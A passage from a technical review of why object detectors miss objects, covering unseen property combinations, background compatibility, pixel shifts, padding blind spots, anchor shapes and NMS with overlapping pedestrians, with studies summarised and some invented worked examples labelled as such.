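| Car C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The neuron's preferred car is the one with the highest average activation, here car A. Three scores describe the neuron:

- selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the average for the preferred car and *b* the average for all the others
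- invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the preferred car across viewpoints)
- specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

The neuron's average activation is 0.9 for car A and 0.1 for the other cars, so its selectivity for the car is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. Its activation for car A ranges from 0.8 to 1.0, which gives an invariance of 0.8. The specialisation is therefore also 0.8. Selectivity for viewpoint, calculated with the same formula but with rows and columns exchanged, is only 0.13. This counts as a category neuron because its selectivity for the car is higher. For a viewpoint neuron, the specialisation score combines selectivity for viewpoint with invariance to the car model.

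Suppose car A from the side is an unseen combination, and a second neuron has the same activations as the first except for 0.2 in that cell. Its selectivity is still 0.75, but its invariance is only 0.2, so its specialisation falls to 0.39. Its activation for car A from the side is no higher than for car B from the front, so it does not identify car A from the side. The first neuron would still identify car A from that view.

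Specialisation rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Most of the difference came from invariance. Madan and colleagues suggest that separate networks specialise more easily because neither has to preserve information for the other's task. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that all the objects were rigid. A pedestrian seen from the side may be standing, striding or bending down, and a grid of categories and viewpoints doesn't capture that variation.

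Detectors such as Faster R-CNN resemble the shared network in that they compute class scores and box corrections from shared features. But predicting a box differs from naming a viewpoint, and the experiment does not show that a detector with separate networks would miss fewer objects. Separate networks also need labels for each property, and most detection data sets don't label coat colour.

### Missing pairs and missing triples

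A much larger study of classifiers supports the finding about separate networks. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image sets and counted an answer as correct only if it named every property correctly. On unseen combinations, models with a separate sub-network for each property had an average accuracy about 21 percentage points higher than that of ConvNeXt, the best standard design.

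Complete separation increased the number of parameters by 300% to 600%. Camposampiero and colleagues obtained much of the benefit with an increase of only 6% to 16%, by giving each property its own first layer and passing the results one at a time through a shared network. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still low for every design. On Cars3D, a set of car images, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 33.9% of them correctly, the partly shared design 43.9% and complete separation 46.7%. On CLEVR, which shows simple solid objects, the figures were 24.7%, 54.3% and 54.0%.

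The study also varied which combinations were missing from training. In the easier tests, certain triples or larger combinations were absent, but every pair of values still occurred. In the hardest tests, some pairs were absent too. On two of the six image sets, most models were nearly perfect when every pair was present but did badly when pairs were missing. On the other sets the difference was smaller, and some models failed even with every pair present. A developer with a limited budget for new images therefore has some reason to fill in missing pairs before missing triples, though the images in the study were simple and the models did not have to find the objects.

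### When unseen combinations can be predicted

A network can work out an unseen combination from others if the values combine by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is addition. If lighting and clothing each add a fixed amount to some quantity *f*, then:

*f*(night, dark) = *f*(night, bright) + *f*(day, dark) − *f*(day, bright)

This is the earlier formula for interaction with the interaction set to zero. Three combinations are enough to determine the fourth.

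Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a more general result that allows for occlusion. Their models work in the opposite direction from a detector. They take the properties of two coloured shapes, such as position, size and colour, and produce an image of both. The proof guarantees correct images for unseen combinations under three main conditions, provided that the model fits its training data perfectly:

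- Every setting of each shape occurs somewhere in training.
- The training images vary enough to reveal each shape's full contribution. If the front shape always covers the same part of the one behind, no image shows what that part looks like.
- The model combines the two shapes by the same rule as the process that made the images.

In the experiments, each training image showed at least one of the shapes in a basic setting while the other varied freely. Wiedemer and colleagues measured the results by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always produces the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on training combinations but −0.50 over all combinations, which is worse than always producing the average image. A network with the correct combining rule built in scored 0.96 on training combinations and 0.95 over all combinations. Even with the correct rule,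 the score over all combinations fell to 0.59 when some parts of the rear shape were hidden in every training image.

The proof does not cover detectors, because their designers do not know an exact rule by which light, fabric, distance and occlusion produce an image. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. One variant of the model violated the second condition and still scored 0.98 over all combinations, so a detector that does not meet the conditions may still handle an unseen combination well.

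Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approached the problem from the other side and derived conditions that a network must meet. They consider a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simple linear classifier that reads the properties from it. The classifier must be right on every combination, and its probabilities must stay the same whichever permitted set of combinations it trains on. For properties with two values, they proved that the embedding must then have two features:

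- It is a sum of one vector for each value, such as one for "night" and one for "dark".
- Changes in different properties are at right angles to each other.

The second feature matters for the earlier example, in which night and dark clothing together pushed a pedestrian's class score below the threshold. If the directions for lighting and clothing were at right angles to the direction that separates pedestrians from background, changing the lighting or clothing would not move the embedding along that direction, so the score would stay the same.

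If an embedding has both features, the classifier can be trained on very few combinations. The training set needs only a starting scene and, for each property, one more scene that differs from it only in that property. For ten properties with two values each, that is 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing networks come to this ideal. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of separate vectors accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% in a baseline. Models with higher percentages also classified unseen combinations more accurately. This correlation across models does not establish that making an embedding more additive would improve accuracy.

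### More images or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether larger training sets solve the problem. They trained classifiers on pairs of properties, such as shape and colour, and controlled how many combinations each value appeared in during training.

When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on the training combinations, even with at least four times as many images. This was an extreme test because the properties were perfectly correlated. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can read the colour from the shape and still get every training label right, and more red squares would not reveal the mistake. The result shows that more images cannot make up for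 a perfect correlation, but it is weaker evidence about the partial correlations in most driving data.

The tests with more combinations are more informative. When training included fewer than 10% of all combinations, accuracy on the rest was no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 60% to 80% when training included 25% to 75% of combinations, and exceeded 90% on most data sets when it included more than 75%. The features became strongly additive only in this last range. These figures are optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose the best version of each network.

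They also proved that two combinations per value are enough if the features are already additive and the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent. However, the networks in this study acquired additive features only after training on most of the combinations.

Pretraining on a large general collection can help, but results are mixed. Uselis and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed and found that every pretrained network they tested did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, though the pretrained networks still improved when the final classifier trained on more combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train the whole network and found that pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. Large collections also have gaps. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images but lacks most of the noun-adjective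 pairs that Uselis and colleagues looked for, such as "melted apple".

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training combinations in richer scenes while keeping the number of images at 40,000. Their models answered questions about rendered scenes with three to six objects. One image set had 192 kinds of object, each a combination of shape, size and material. The team reserved 20% of these kinds for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20%. With features from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, and the larger of two question-answering networks, accuracy on scenes with the reserved objects fell from 85.4% to 70.3% to 55.4% as the number of training combinations decreased. Accuracy on the training combinations rose, as it had for Madan and colleagues.

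More variety could also make up for having fewer images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with all 40,000 from the next most varied set.

Kapl and colleagues also tested a model that received the true properties of every object instead of an image. It answered almost every question about the reserved objects correctly when training included 80% of the combinations, but its accuracy barely reached 80% when training included only 20% of them. Because the model received no image, its errors arose in the later layers, which had learned to use the properties only in familiar combinations. A detector could likewise miss an object despite good features if the layers that turn those features into class scores depend on combinations from training.

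### Failures inside the training range

A data set with wide coverage does not guarantee good results either. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about half a million rendered images of 11 kinds of object. They rendered each object 1,000 times, placing the camera and one to four lights at random, with settings spread evenly over a fixed range. All objects had the same material and background, so the classifiers could not use either to tell them apart.

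Ten numbers describe the camera in each image, including its position, direction and field of view. If these varied independently and a tester divided each number's range into three bins, the 1,000 images of one object would include about 111 for each combination of bins from two numbers and about 37 for each combination from three. But they could cover at most 1,000 of the 59,049 combinations of all ten.

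ResNet-18 classified 75% of new images from the training range correctly. The best of the seven networks reached 82%, and a vision transformer reached 58%. The team then took correctly classified images and made small changes to the camera or the lights, staying within the training range, until the network misclassified them. For ResNet-18, changing the camera caused an error in 71% of the images, with an average change of under 2% of the range. Changing the lights caused an error in 42%, with an average change of 6.5%. For the vision transformer, the rates were 85% for the camera and 65% for the lights.

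These rates come from a search for the worst case nearby, so they are not miss rates. A network that is wrong on a quarter of ordinary images also has many errors for the search to find. But high accuracy does not rule out such errors. In a simpler test, the same team trained networks to separate points from two ranges of numbers that did not overlap. The networks were right on more than 99% of new points, but the search found an error close to nearly every correctly classified point unless the training set was very large. When the team increased the number of coordinates per point from 20 to 100, the amount of training data needed to prevent this grew almost 100-fold.

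Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera settings of the misclassified images and found no clear pattern. Errors occurred throughout the range and were not noticeably more common for unusual viewpoints or upside-down objects. If the errors are scattered like this, no combination of coarse values describes them, and a tester who tries one image per combination will find them only by chance. However, the plots showed the camera's position, target, tilt and field of view separately, so they could have hidden a weakness limited to, say, low camera positions with a wide field of view.

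## Learned associations between objects and their surroundings

An object's class and its background also form a combination, and some combinations, such as trains on tracks or boats on water, are far more common than others. Railway track is therefore good evidence for a train in training photographs, and a detector can learn to use it. This usually improves detection, but it can cause the detector to miss an object that is somewhere unusual.

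### How surroundings become evidence

Detectors learn these associations from objects and surroundings that appear together in the training data. Suppose 2% of all training images contain a train, but 60% of images with railway track do. The presence of track then raises the probability of a train from 2% to 60%. Borji measured how well surroundings predict an object by training a classifier on the area around each object in COCO, without the object itself. It named the missing object correctly in 69.7% of cases, compared with 86.7% for a classifier trained on the objects alone.

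The network also needs access to the surroundings. The features in one grid cell depend on a patch of the image called the cell's receptive field, and every layer of filters widens that patch. On a grid with one cell for every 16 pixels, a layer of 3 × 3 filters widens the patch by 32 pixels, so ten such layers widen it by 320. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, note that the receptive field covers the full image in the last layers. In transformers, attention can directly combine features from distant parts of the image.

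If railway track helps a detector distinguish a blurred train from a row of containers, weights that use the track lower the training loss. The loss has no term that depends on whether the evidence came from the object or the ground beside it.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example from CLIP, used to classify whole images. Across all images with railway tracks in the background, CLIP's most frequent answers included "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the object was something else.

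The effect of a background therefore depends on the object's class. Railway track raises the score for a train and may lower it for a cow. The effect also depends on how clearly the object is visible. The invented figures below give the evidence for a pedestrian in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence can be added.

| Pedestrian (invented data) | Appearance | Surroundings | Probability |
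|---|---|---|---|
| Near, at a crossing | +3 | +1 | 98% |
| Near, on a motorway | +3 | −1 | 88% |
| Distant and dark, at a crossing | −0.5 | +1 | 62% |
| Distant and dark, on a motorway | −0.5 | −1 | 18% |

The motorway lowers the probability by 10 points for the near pedestrian and by 44 for the distant one. With a threshold of 50%, the detector misses only the distant, dark pedestrian on the motorway.

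### Objects moved between photographs

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested what happens when an object appears in the wrong place by cutting an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasting it at many positions in an image of a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it a chair at another. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup or a book at some positions, and relabel a chair as a couch at one.

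Rosenfeld and colleagues then moved pasted objects across 29 images in five-pixel steps and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after. With a loose matching rule, the boxes changed at 20.6% of positions, or 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original boxes. Most of the changes therefore came from objects hiding one another, but some occurred without any overlap.

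The pixels around an object, both inside and outside its bounding box, can change the class a detector assigns. YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and still did so after the team blanked out everything outside the cat's box. When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

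An unfamiliar pair of classes cannot be the only cause of such errors, because copying an object elsewhere in its own photograph also produced them. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the hard edges left by pasting and NMS removing overlapping boxes.

Borji repeated the test with nine objects pasted onto 100 fashion photographs and found no dramatic failure overall. Averaged over four detectors, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 87.0 for the bear and 82.0 for the cake, but only 6.3 for the surfboard and 23.2 for the oven. Borji thought the surfboard and oven looked somewhat hard for people too. The low figures cannot be attributed to the setting without scores for the same cut-outs in ordinary scenes.

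### One extra object

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) introduces MetaOD, which automatically tests detectors with this kind of disturbance. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two outputs, so it needs no labels. If a tester adds an object to a photograph without covering anything, the detector should still find everything it found before. MetaOD cuts objects out of photographs, picks one that resembles an object already in the scene, resizes it to match and pastes it nearby.

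Wang tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public detectors. Of 292,206 edited images, 38,345 (13.1%) changed the results for the original objects, with rates from 10.5% to 15.6% across the eight detectors. In one street scene, an added vehicle made a detector miss a cyclist and several cars. Not all of the changes were new misses. MetaOD treats the detector's output on the original image as the truth, so it also counts a failure when a false box from that image disappears.

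The failures are also weak evidence about unusual backgrounds, since MetaOD deliberately adds objects that suit the scene. In a preliminary test with a pasted bird, positions close to an existing object caused 2,529 failures and random positions caused 1,454. This suggests that the failures come more from a local disturbance of the features or candidate boxes than from a mismatch with the whole scene.

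Wang also retrained a small detector, SSD MobileNet, on 900 driving photographs and then continued training in three ways:

| Images in the last 10,000 training steps | mAP |
|---|---|
| The same 900 photographs | 9.3 |
| The 900 photographs and 900 edited images that had caused failures | 10.5 |
| The 900 photographs and 900 edited images not selected for failures | 8.6 |

The gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence because the evaluation set had only 100 images. Wang also reused the labels of the original photographs, so the added object had no box. Training on these labels penalises the detector for finding that object, which may be one reason the unselected images lowered the score.

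### Backgrounds chosen by compatibility

A tester has to choose backgrounds systematically to test the effect of the background itself. Liao and Chen did this for image classifiers in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*. Their method extracts keywords such as "sky" and "tree" from a photograph, then follows links between words that occur in the same images to reach more distantly related scenes, such as a vegetable garden. They plotted each classifier's responses against the semantic distance of the new background. Four classifiers with the same accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy produced different patterns. Randomly chosen backgrounds gave patterns that changed from one test run to the next.

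Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, applied a similar idea to detectors. They measured the compatibility of an object class *o* and a type of place *p* by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log₂ [*P*(*o*, *p*) / (*P*(*o*) × *P*(*p*))] / −log₂ *P*(*o*, *p*)

Here *P*(*o*, *p*) is the share of images that show the object in that type of place, and *P*(*o*) and *P*(*p*) are the shares for the object and the place separately. The result is 0 if the two are independent, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do.

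Suppose that 400 of 10,000 images contain a boat and 100 show a harbour. If the two were independent, 4 images would contain both, and the NPMI would be 0. If 50 images contain both, the numerator is log₂ (0.005 / 0.0004), or 3.64, and the denominator is 7.64, so the NPMI is 0.48. If only one image contains both, the NPMI is −0.15. In the real data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

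Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these shares by running an open-vocabulary detector on about 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of place. They then took 1,079 COCO images with one object each, cut the object out along its outline and placed it on 30 new backgrounds that ranged from incompatible to highly compatible. To make the object look less artificial in its new setting, they trimmed and softened its edge, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% and blurred it slightly.

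The table compares five detectors on the new backgrounds with the same detectors on the original images.

| Detector | Average precision, as a fraction of the original | Change in misses | Change in false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +159% | −48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +152% | −33% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +184% | −53% |

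Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its average precision although it missed more than three times as many objects. Average precision also depends on false detections, which became rarer, partly because Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds that contained no detectable objects.

Misses were least common at middling compatibility and rose towards both ends. To find out why, Zlotnikov and colleagues followed one object in each of 4,952 images and checked whether the detectors gave any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, even one with a confidence of only 0.01. The table divides the results into five equal groups and gives the average change from the original images.

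| NPMI | Objects with at least one such box | Confidence, where a box remained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable background mainly stops detectors from forming a box, and that lower confidence plays a minor part. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because the objects whose scores fell most may be missing from the last column. The conclusion also seems to conflict with Miller and colleagues, who found that Faster R-CNN had usually put a box around a missed object but classified it as background. However, such a box may never reach the detector's final output, which is where Zlotnikov and colleagues looked.

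### Context or pasting artefacts

They explain the U-shape by arguing that few cues support an object in an incompatible scene, while in a highly compatible scene the detector has learned narrow expectations about lighting, scale and position that a pasted object often violates. Alternatively, detectors may miss pasted objects because of visible seams, light from the wrong side or missing shadows, and these faults could be worse in some scenes than in others.

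When the team moved an object within its original scene, misses rose by 16% on average, compared with 90% to 227% for new backgrounds. The two tests used different images, but the gap is large enough that cutting and pasting alone probably explains only a small part of the drop. The team also tried five levels of blending, from a raw paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the drop varied, but the curve kept its U shape, so seams are unlikely to have caused that shape. However, no level of blending corrected shadows or perspective.

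The strongest evidence against artefacts as the explanation comes from unedited COCO photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues divided 36,335 objects into five groups by how compatible they were with the scene they were photographed in. Detectors again did best on the middle group. Misses were 29% to 66% higher in the least compatible group than in the middle group, and average precision was 23% to 35% lower. In the most compatible group, misses were 8% to 23% higher and average precision 6% to 14% lower.

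These photographs have no artefacts, but they also lack controls. Objects in highly compatible scenes may be smaller or more crowded, like cups in a kitchen. The groups also contain different classes, because a common object cannot reach a high NPMI. If an object appears in 40% of all images and a type of place in 0.3%, their NPMI is at most 0.16, even if every image of that place contains the object.

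The drop at the compatible end is therefore harder to explain than the drop at the other end. The team's explanation relies on pasted objects that violate expectations, so it cannot account for a drop in photographs without pasted objects. When the team ranked the new backgrounds by how often object and scene occur together, without the normalisation in NPMI, performance rose and then levelled off instead of falling.

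The drop for incompatible scenes appeared with both rankings and in unedited photographs, but a lack of supporting cues may not fully explain it. A plain coloured background also lacks these cues, but it reduced the share of objects with a box by only 2.8%, compared with 22.5% for the least compatible scenes. An incompatible scene may count as evidence against the object, or its clutter may hide the object's outline. The comparison is imperfect because the other objects in the image remained visible on the plain backgrounds.

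### The cost of removing context

Surroundings help a detector most when the object itself provides little information. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) cites earlier work in which context improved detection in noisy or poor-quality images and under heavy occlusion. A distant pedestrian may be only a few dark pixels, and a pavement under those pixels is a legitimate reason to prefer "pedestrian" to "bin bag".

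Borji placed single COCO objects on a white background to measure how much removing context hurts detection. The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, and large ones more than 96 × 96.

| Image | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 21.5 | 46.6 |
| Background removed, all objects kept | 17.5 | 48.6 |
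| One object on white | 7.5 | 49.9 |

Without any context, the detector lost about two thirds of its score on small objects but did slightly better on large ones. Most of the loss on small objects came from removing the other objects rather than the background. For detecting a computer mouse, the keyboard next to it may therefore matter more than the desk under it. A tester who varies only the background would miss the effect of the other objects.

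Giving a detector explicit information about context often improves it only slightly. In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017) reviewed 12 papers that did this. For most classes, most of the methods gained less than 2 points of average precision. One reason is that context can help to reject a false "boat" in a kitchen, but it seldom helps to tell a well-placed box from a badly placed one around the same boat, because both boxes have nearly the same surroundings.

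Engineers can try to make a detector depend less on context by training it on objects in new places, but the results conflict. Dvornik and colleagues pasted objects at random positions in training photographs and found no improvement with any blending method. Accuracy rose when a second network chose positions that suited the object, especially when labelled images were scarce. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on about 118,000 COCO images plus 11,000 with swapped backgrounds, including incompatible ones, and misses on ordinary photographs fell from 0.123 to 0.101 per image. Their much larger training set and the small share of edited images may explain the difference.

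Adding images with shrunken objects also reduced misses, to 0.097, so the gain on ordinary photographs was not specific to context. On swapped backgrounds, retraining with such images helped more than any other variant, but it raised average precision only slightly, from 35% to 39% of its level on unedited images.

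## How the detector's parts tie position, size and overlap together

Even if a training set contained every combination equally often, an object could still be harder to detect at one position than at another, and a detector could still miss a person standing close behind someone else. Several of the steps that turn pixels into boxes follow rules that engineers set before training. Their effect on an object depends on where it falls on a grid, the size and shape of its box, and how much that box overlaps neighbouring boxes.

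### Small objects and the sampling grid

As a detector extracts features, it repeatedly downsamples them to a coarser grid. Max pooling, a common way of doing this, keeps only the highest value in each small block. Suppose a row contains one bright object: 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0. Keeping the higher value of each pair gives 0 1 0 0. If the object moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0, which pools to 0 1 1 0. The object is now twice as wide in the coarser row, although only its position has changed.

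Small objects are the most vulnerable to this because they cover few cells. On a grid with one cell for every 16 pixels, a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide fits inside a single cell at 7 of the 16 possible horizontal positions and straddles two cells at the other 9. An object 160 pixels wide fills at least nine whole cells at every position.

To measure the effect on detectors, Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each COCO validation image in a black frame at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. They then searched for the choices of position that gave the highest and lowest average precision over the whole set. The table shows the results at an IoU of 0.5.

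| Detector | Original position | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The gaps of 5 to 8 points are differences between two deliberate selections, so an ordinary camera movement would change the average much less. But for a single object, a shift of one pixel can turn a detection into a miss. In one of Manfredi and Wang's examples, the predicted label for an animal changed from elephant to cow. They did not break the results down by object size, so the claim that small objects suffer most is inferred from the geometry of the grid.

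More training data seems to help little. Only CenterNet was trained with extensive random cropping, which shows the network objects at many positions, and it had the widest gap of the three detectors. Its design also differs from the others, which may explain some of that gap. On aerial photographs, where objects have no usual place in the frame, the gaps were still 4.8 to 5.8 points. Changes to the network did more. Blurring the features slightly before each downsampling step narrowed Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points, though giving CenterNet an output grid as fine as the image narrowed its gap only from 8.1 to 7.6.

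Newer networks that supply features for many tasks have the same weakness as these older detectors. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel and checked whether the network's features still had the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. Some one-pixel shift changed the neighbour for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images. The predicted class changed for fewer images, 7% and 15% respectively.

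AFC, a network designed to avoid this problem, did better, with 10% for the neighbour and 3% for the class, but it was less accurate than DINOv2. Its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side come back on the other, whereas a turning camera brings new pixels into the picture. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies a similar idea to a transformer, which kept more of its accuracy under realistic shifts than several standard transformers. Both studies tested classification, so they don't show how many misses such designs would prevent in a detector.

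### Padding and blind spots

When a filter that covers 3 × 3 cells is centred on the edge of the image, some of those cells fall outside it and have no values. Most networks therefore surround each grid with a border of zeros, called padding. The zeros alter the features next to the border, and each further layer spreads this effect deeper into the grid.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced a detection failure to this border. A traffic-light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a road sequence but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down in the picture. The detector was an SSD, a one-stage design that predicts small objects from a fine grid and larger ones from coarser grids.

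The team gave the network an input of zeros, so any pattern in the features had to come from the network. Lines appeared parallel to the borders. On the grid for small objects, these lines raised the background score and lowered the traffic-light score in a band near the top. A clearly visible light in this band scored only 7%, but the same light scored high when the team shifted the whole scene up or down. The failure therefore required a particular combination of size and vertical position.

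Part of the trouble is padding that the network uses on only one side. Suppose a row of 8 pixels has a zero added at each end, and a filter 3 pixels wide moves along it two pixels at a time. The filter covers positions 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, so it uses the zero at position 0 but never reaches the one at position 9. With 9 pixels, a fifth step covers positions 8–10 and includes the zero on the right. The usual input size for image classifiers, 224 × 224, causes the one-sided pattern at every downsampling layer of some standard networks. Alsallakh and colleagues trained five classifiers on images one pixel larger in each direction, with no added picture content, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

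Replacing the zeros with mirrored copies of the values at the edge let the traffic-light detector find lights in its former blind spot. The failure came from the detector's design, and fixing it required no additional photographs.

### Accuracy by image zone

Detectors generally do worse near the border, and padding might seem to explain this too. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided images into five nested zones and calculated average precision for each zone from the boxes whose centres lay in it. The outermost zone covers 36% of the image and the innermost 4%. The table gives some of their results on COCO, including those for GFocal, a one-stage detector.

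| Detector | Whole image | Outermost zone | Innermost zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 |
| GFocal, smaller version | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 |
| GFocal, larger version | 46.1 | 37.0 | 49.3 |

DETR and the smaller GFocal have the same overall score, but DETR is better in the centre and worse at the border. Zheng and colleagues also found the drop towards the border when they compared only objects of similar size.

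They then separated the effect of an object's position from the effect of the kind of object that tends to be there. They cut 14,976 objects out of photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, scaled them to one size and arranged them in a 3 × 3 grid on black images. Detection was no longer best in the central square and could be worst there. Objects from the middle of a photograph were easier to detect than objects from the edge, wherever the team put them in the grid. The network's features for the two groups also differed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that photographers put their subjects in the middle, so detectors train on too few objects of the kind that appear near the border.

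Many border objects may instead be harder to detect because the edge of the photograph cuts them off, and they would stay cut off when moved. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion and blur may contribute, but the data sets lack labels for them. In both cases, the cause would be in the pictures rather than the padding. In support of this, changing the padding in GFocal's final layers slightly lowered precision in the outermost zone, from 31.1 to 30.4.

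Giving border objects more weight in training helped more on some data sets than on others. Relaxing the rule for choosing training examples near the border raised precision in the outermost zone from 34.3 to 37.6 on VOC and from 60.8 to 65.7 on a set of fruit photographs, but by only 0.1 on COCO.

These results do not conflict with the blind spot in the traffic-light detector, because an average over a wide zone can easily hide a narrow band where the detector misses objects of one size. To find such a band, a tester has to move the same object through the image in small steps.

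### Anchors, pyramid levels and the shape of a box

Anchors make the amount of training an object provides depend on its shape. In many detectors, an anchor becomes a positive training example only if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold. The pedestrian detector in *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used anchors with height-to-width ratios of 1, 2 and 3.

An upright person 30 pixels wide and 90 tall can match the tallest of these shapes exactly. If the person lies down, the box is 90 pixels wide and 30 tall, and the best possible match is a square anchor 52 pixels wide. The two boxes share 1,560 of the 3,840 square pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, no anchor qualifies, whatever its size or position. Chu and colleagues' anchors for COCO include a shape twice as wide as it is tall, which reaches an IoU of 0.69.

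Detectors often relax the rule by also assigning every object its best anchor. The lying person then provides one positive example, while an upright person may provide several. The network can still stretch a square anchor into a wide box, so a miss is not certain. But the number of positive anchors matters. When Zheng and colleagues reduced it in the middle of the image, precision became higher at the border, the reverse of the usual pattern.

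People lying down are also rare in street photographs, so the data and the detector's design both make this combination harder to detect. More photographs of them would add positive examples, and a wide anchor would increase the number of positive examples from each photograph.

A feature pyramid ties size to position on the grid by giving a detector several grids, or levels, with fine ones for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. The area of an object's box usually determines its level. Suppose the level with one cell for every 8 pixels handles boxes with an area of about 64 × 64 pixels. A square road sign of that size is eight cells wide. A pedestrian 32 pixels wide and 128 tall has the same area but is only four cells wide, so its detection is more sensitive to sideways shifts. A fault in one level, like the band in the traffic-light detector, affects only the sizes that level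 handles.

In crowds, one anchor may overlap two people almost equally, but it can learn to predict only one of them. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes*, a 2025 paper, calls such anchors ambiguous and changes how training assigns them. Even if a detector predicts both people well, it may then delete one of the boxes.

### Overlapping people and NMS

NMS treats two heavily overlapping boxes of the same class as detections of the same object. In the earlier invented example, a pedestrian in bright clothing scored 0.80 by day and one in dark clothing 0.55, both well above the detector's threshold of 0.3. Now the two stand close together, and each has a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. NMS deletes a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.5.

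| Situation (invented data) | IoU | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrians, boxes 10 pixels apart | 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.55 | NMS deletes the dark pedestrian's box |
| The same, but the darker person is a cyclist | 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.55 | Both boxes remain |
| Two pedestrians, boxes 20 pixels apart | 0.33 | 0.80 and 0.55 | Both boxes remain |
| The dark pedestrian has the higher score | 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.85 | NMS deletes the bright pedestrian's box |

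The detector misses the pedestrian in dark clothing in this way only when a neighbour of the same class has a heavily overlapping box and a higher score. Because the boxes share a class and overlap heavily, the detector discards the one with the lower score. Dark clothing therefore doesn't cause this kind of miss when the pedestrian stands alone, but it can in a crowd.

Chu and colleagues measured how often detectors miss overlapping people in *CrowdHuman* (2018), a collection of photographs. Each image has about 23 people and 2.4 pairs whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5. A Faster R-CNN detector with a feature pyramid found 85.0% of the people without such an overlap but only 64.9% of those with one. On the street photographs of CityPersons, the figures were 92.9% and 59.3%, though only 108 people there overlapped that much.

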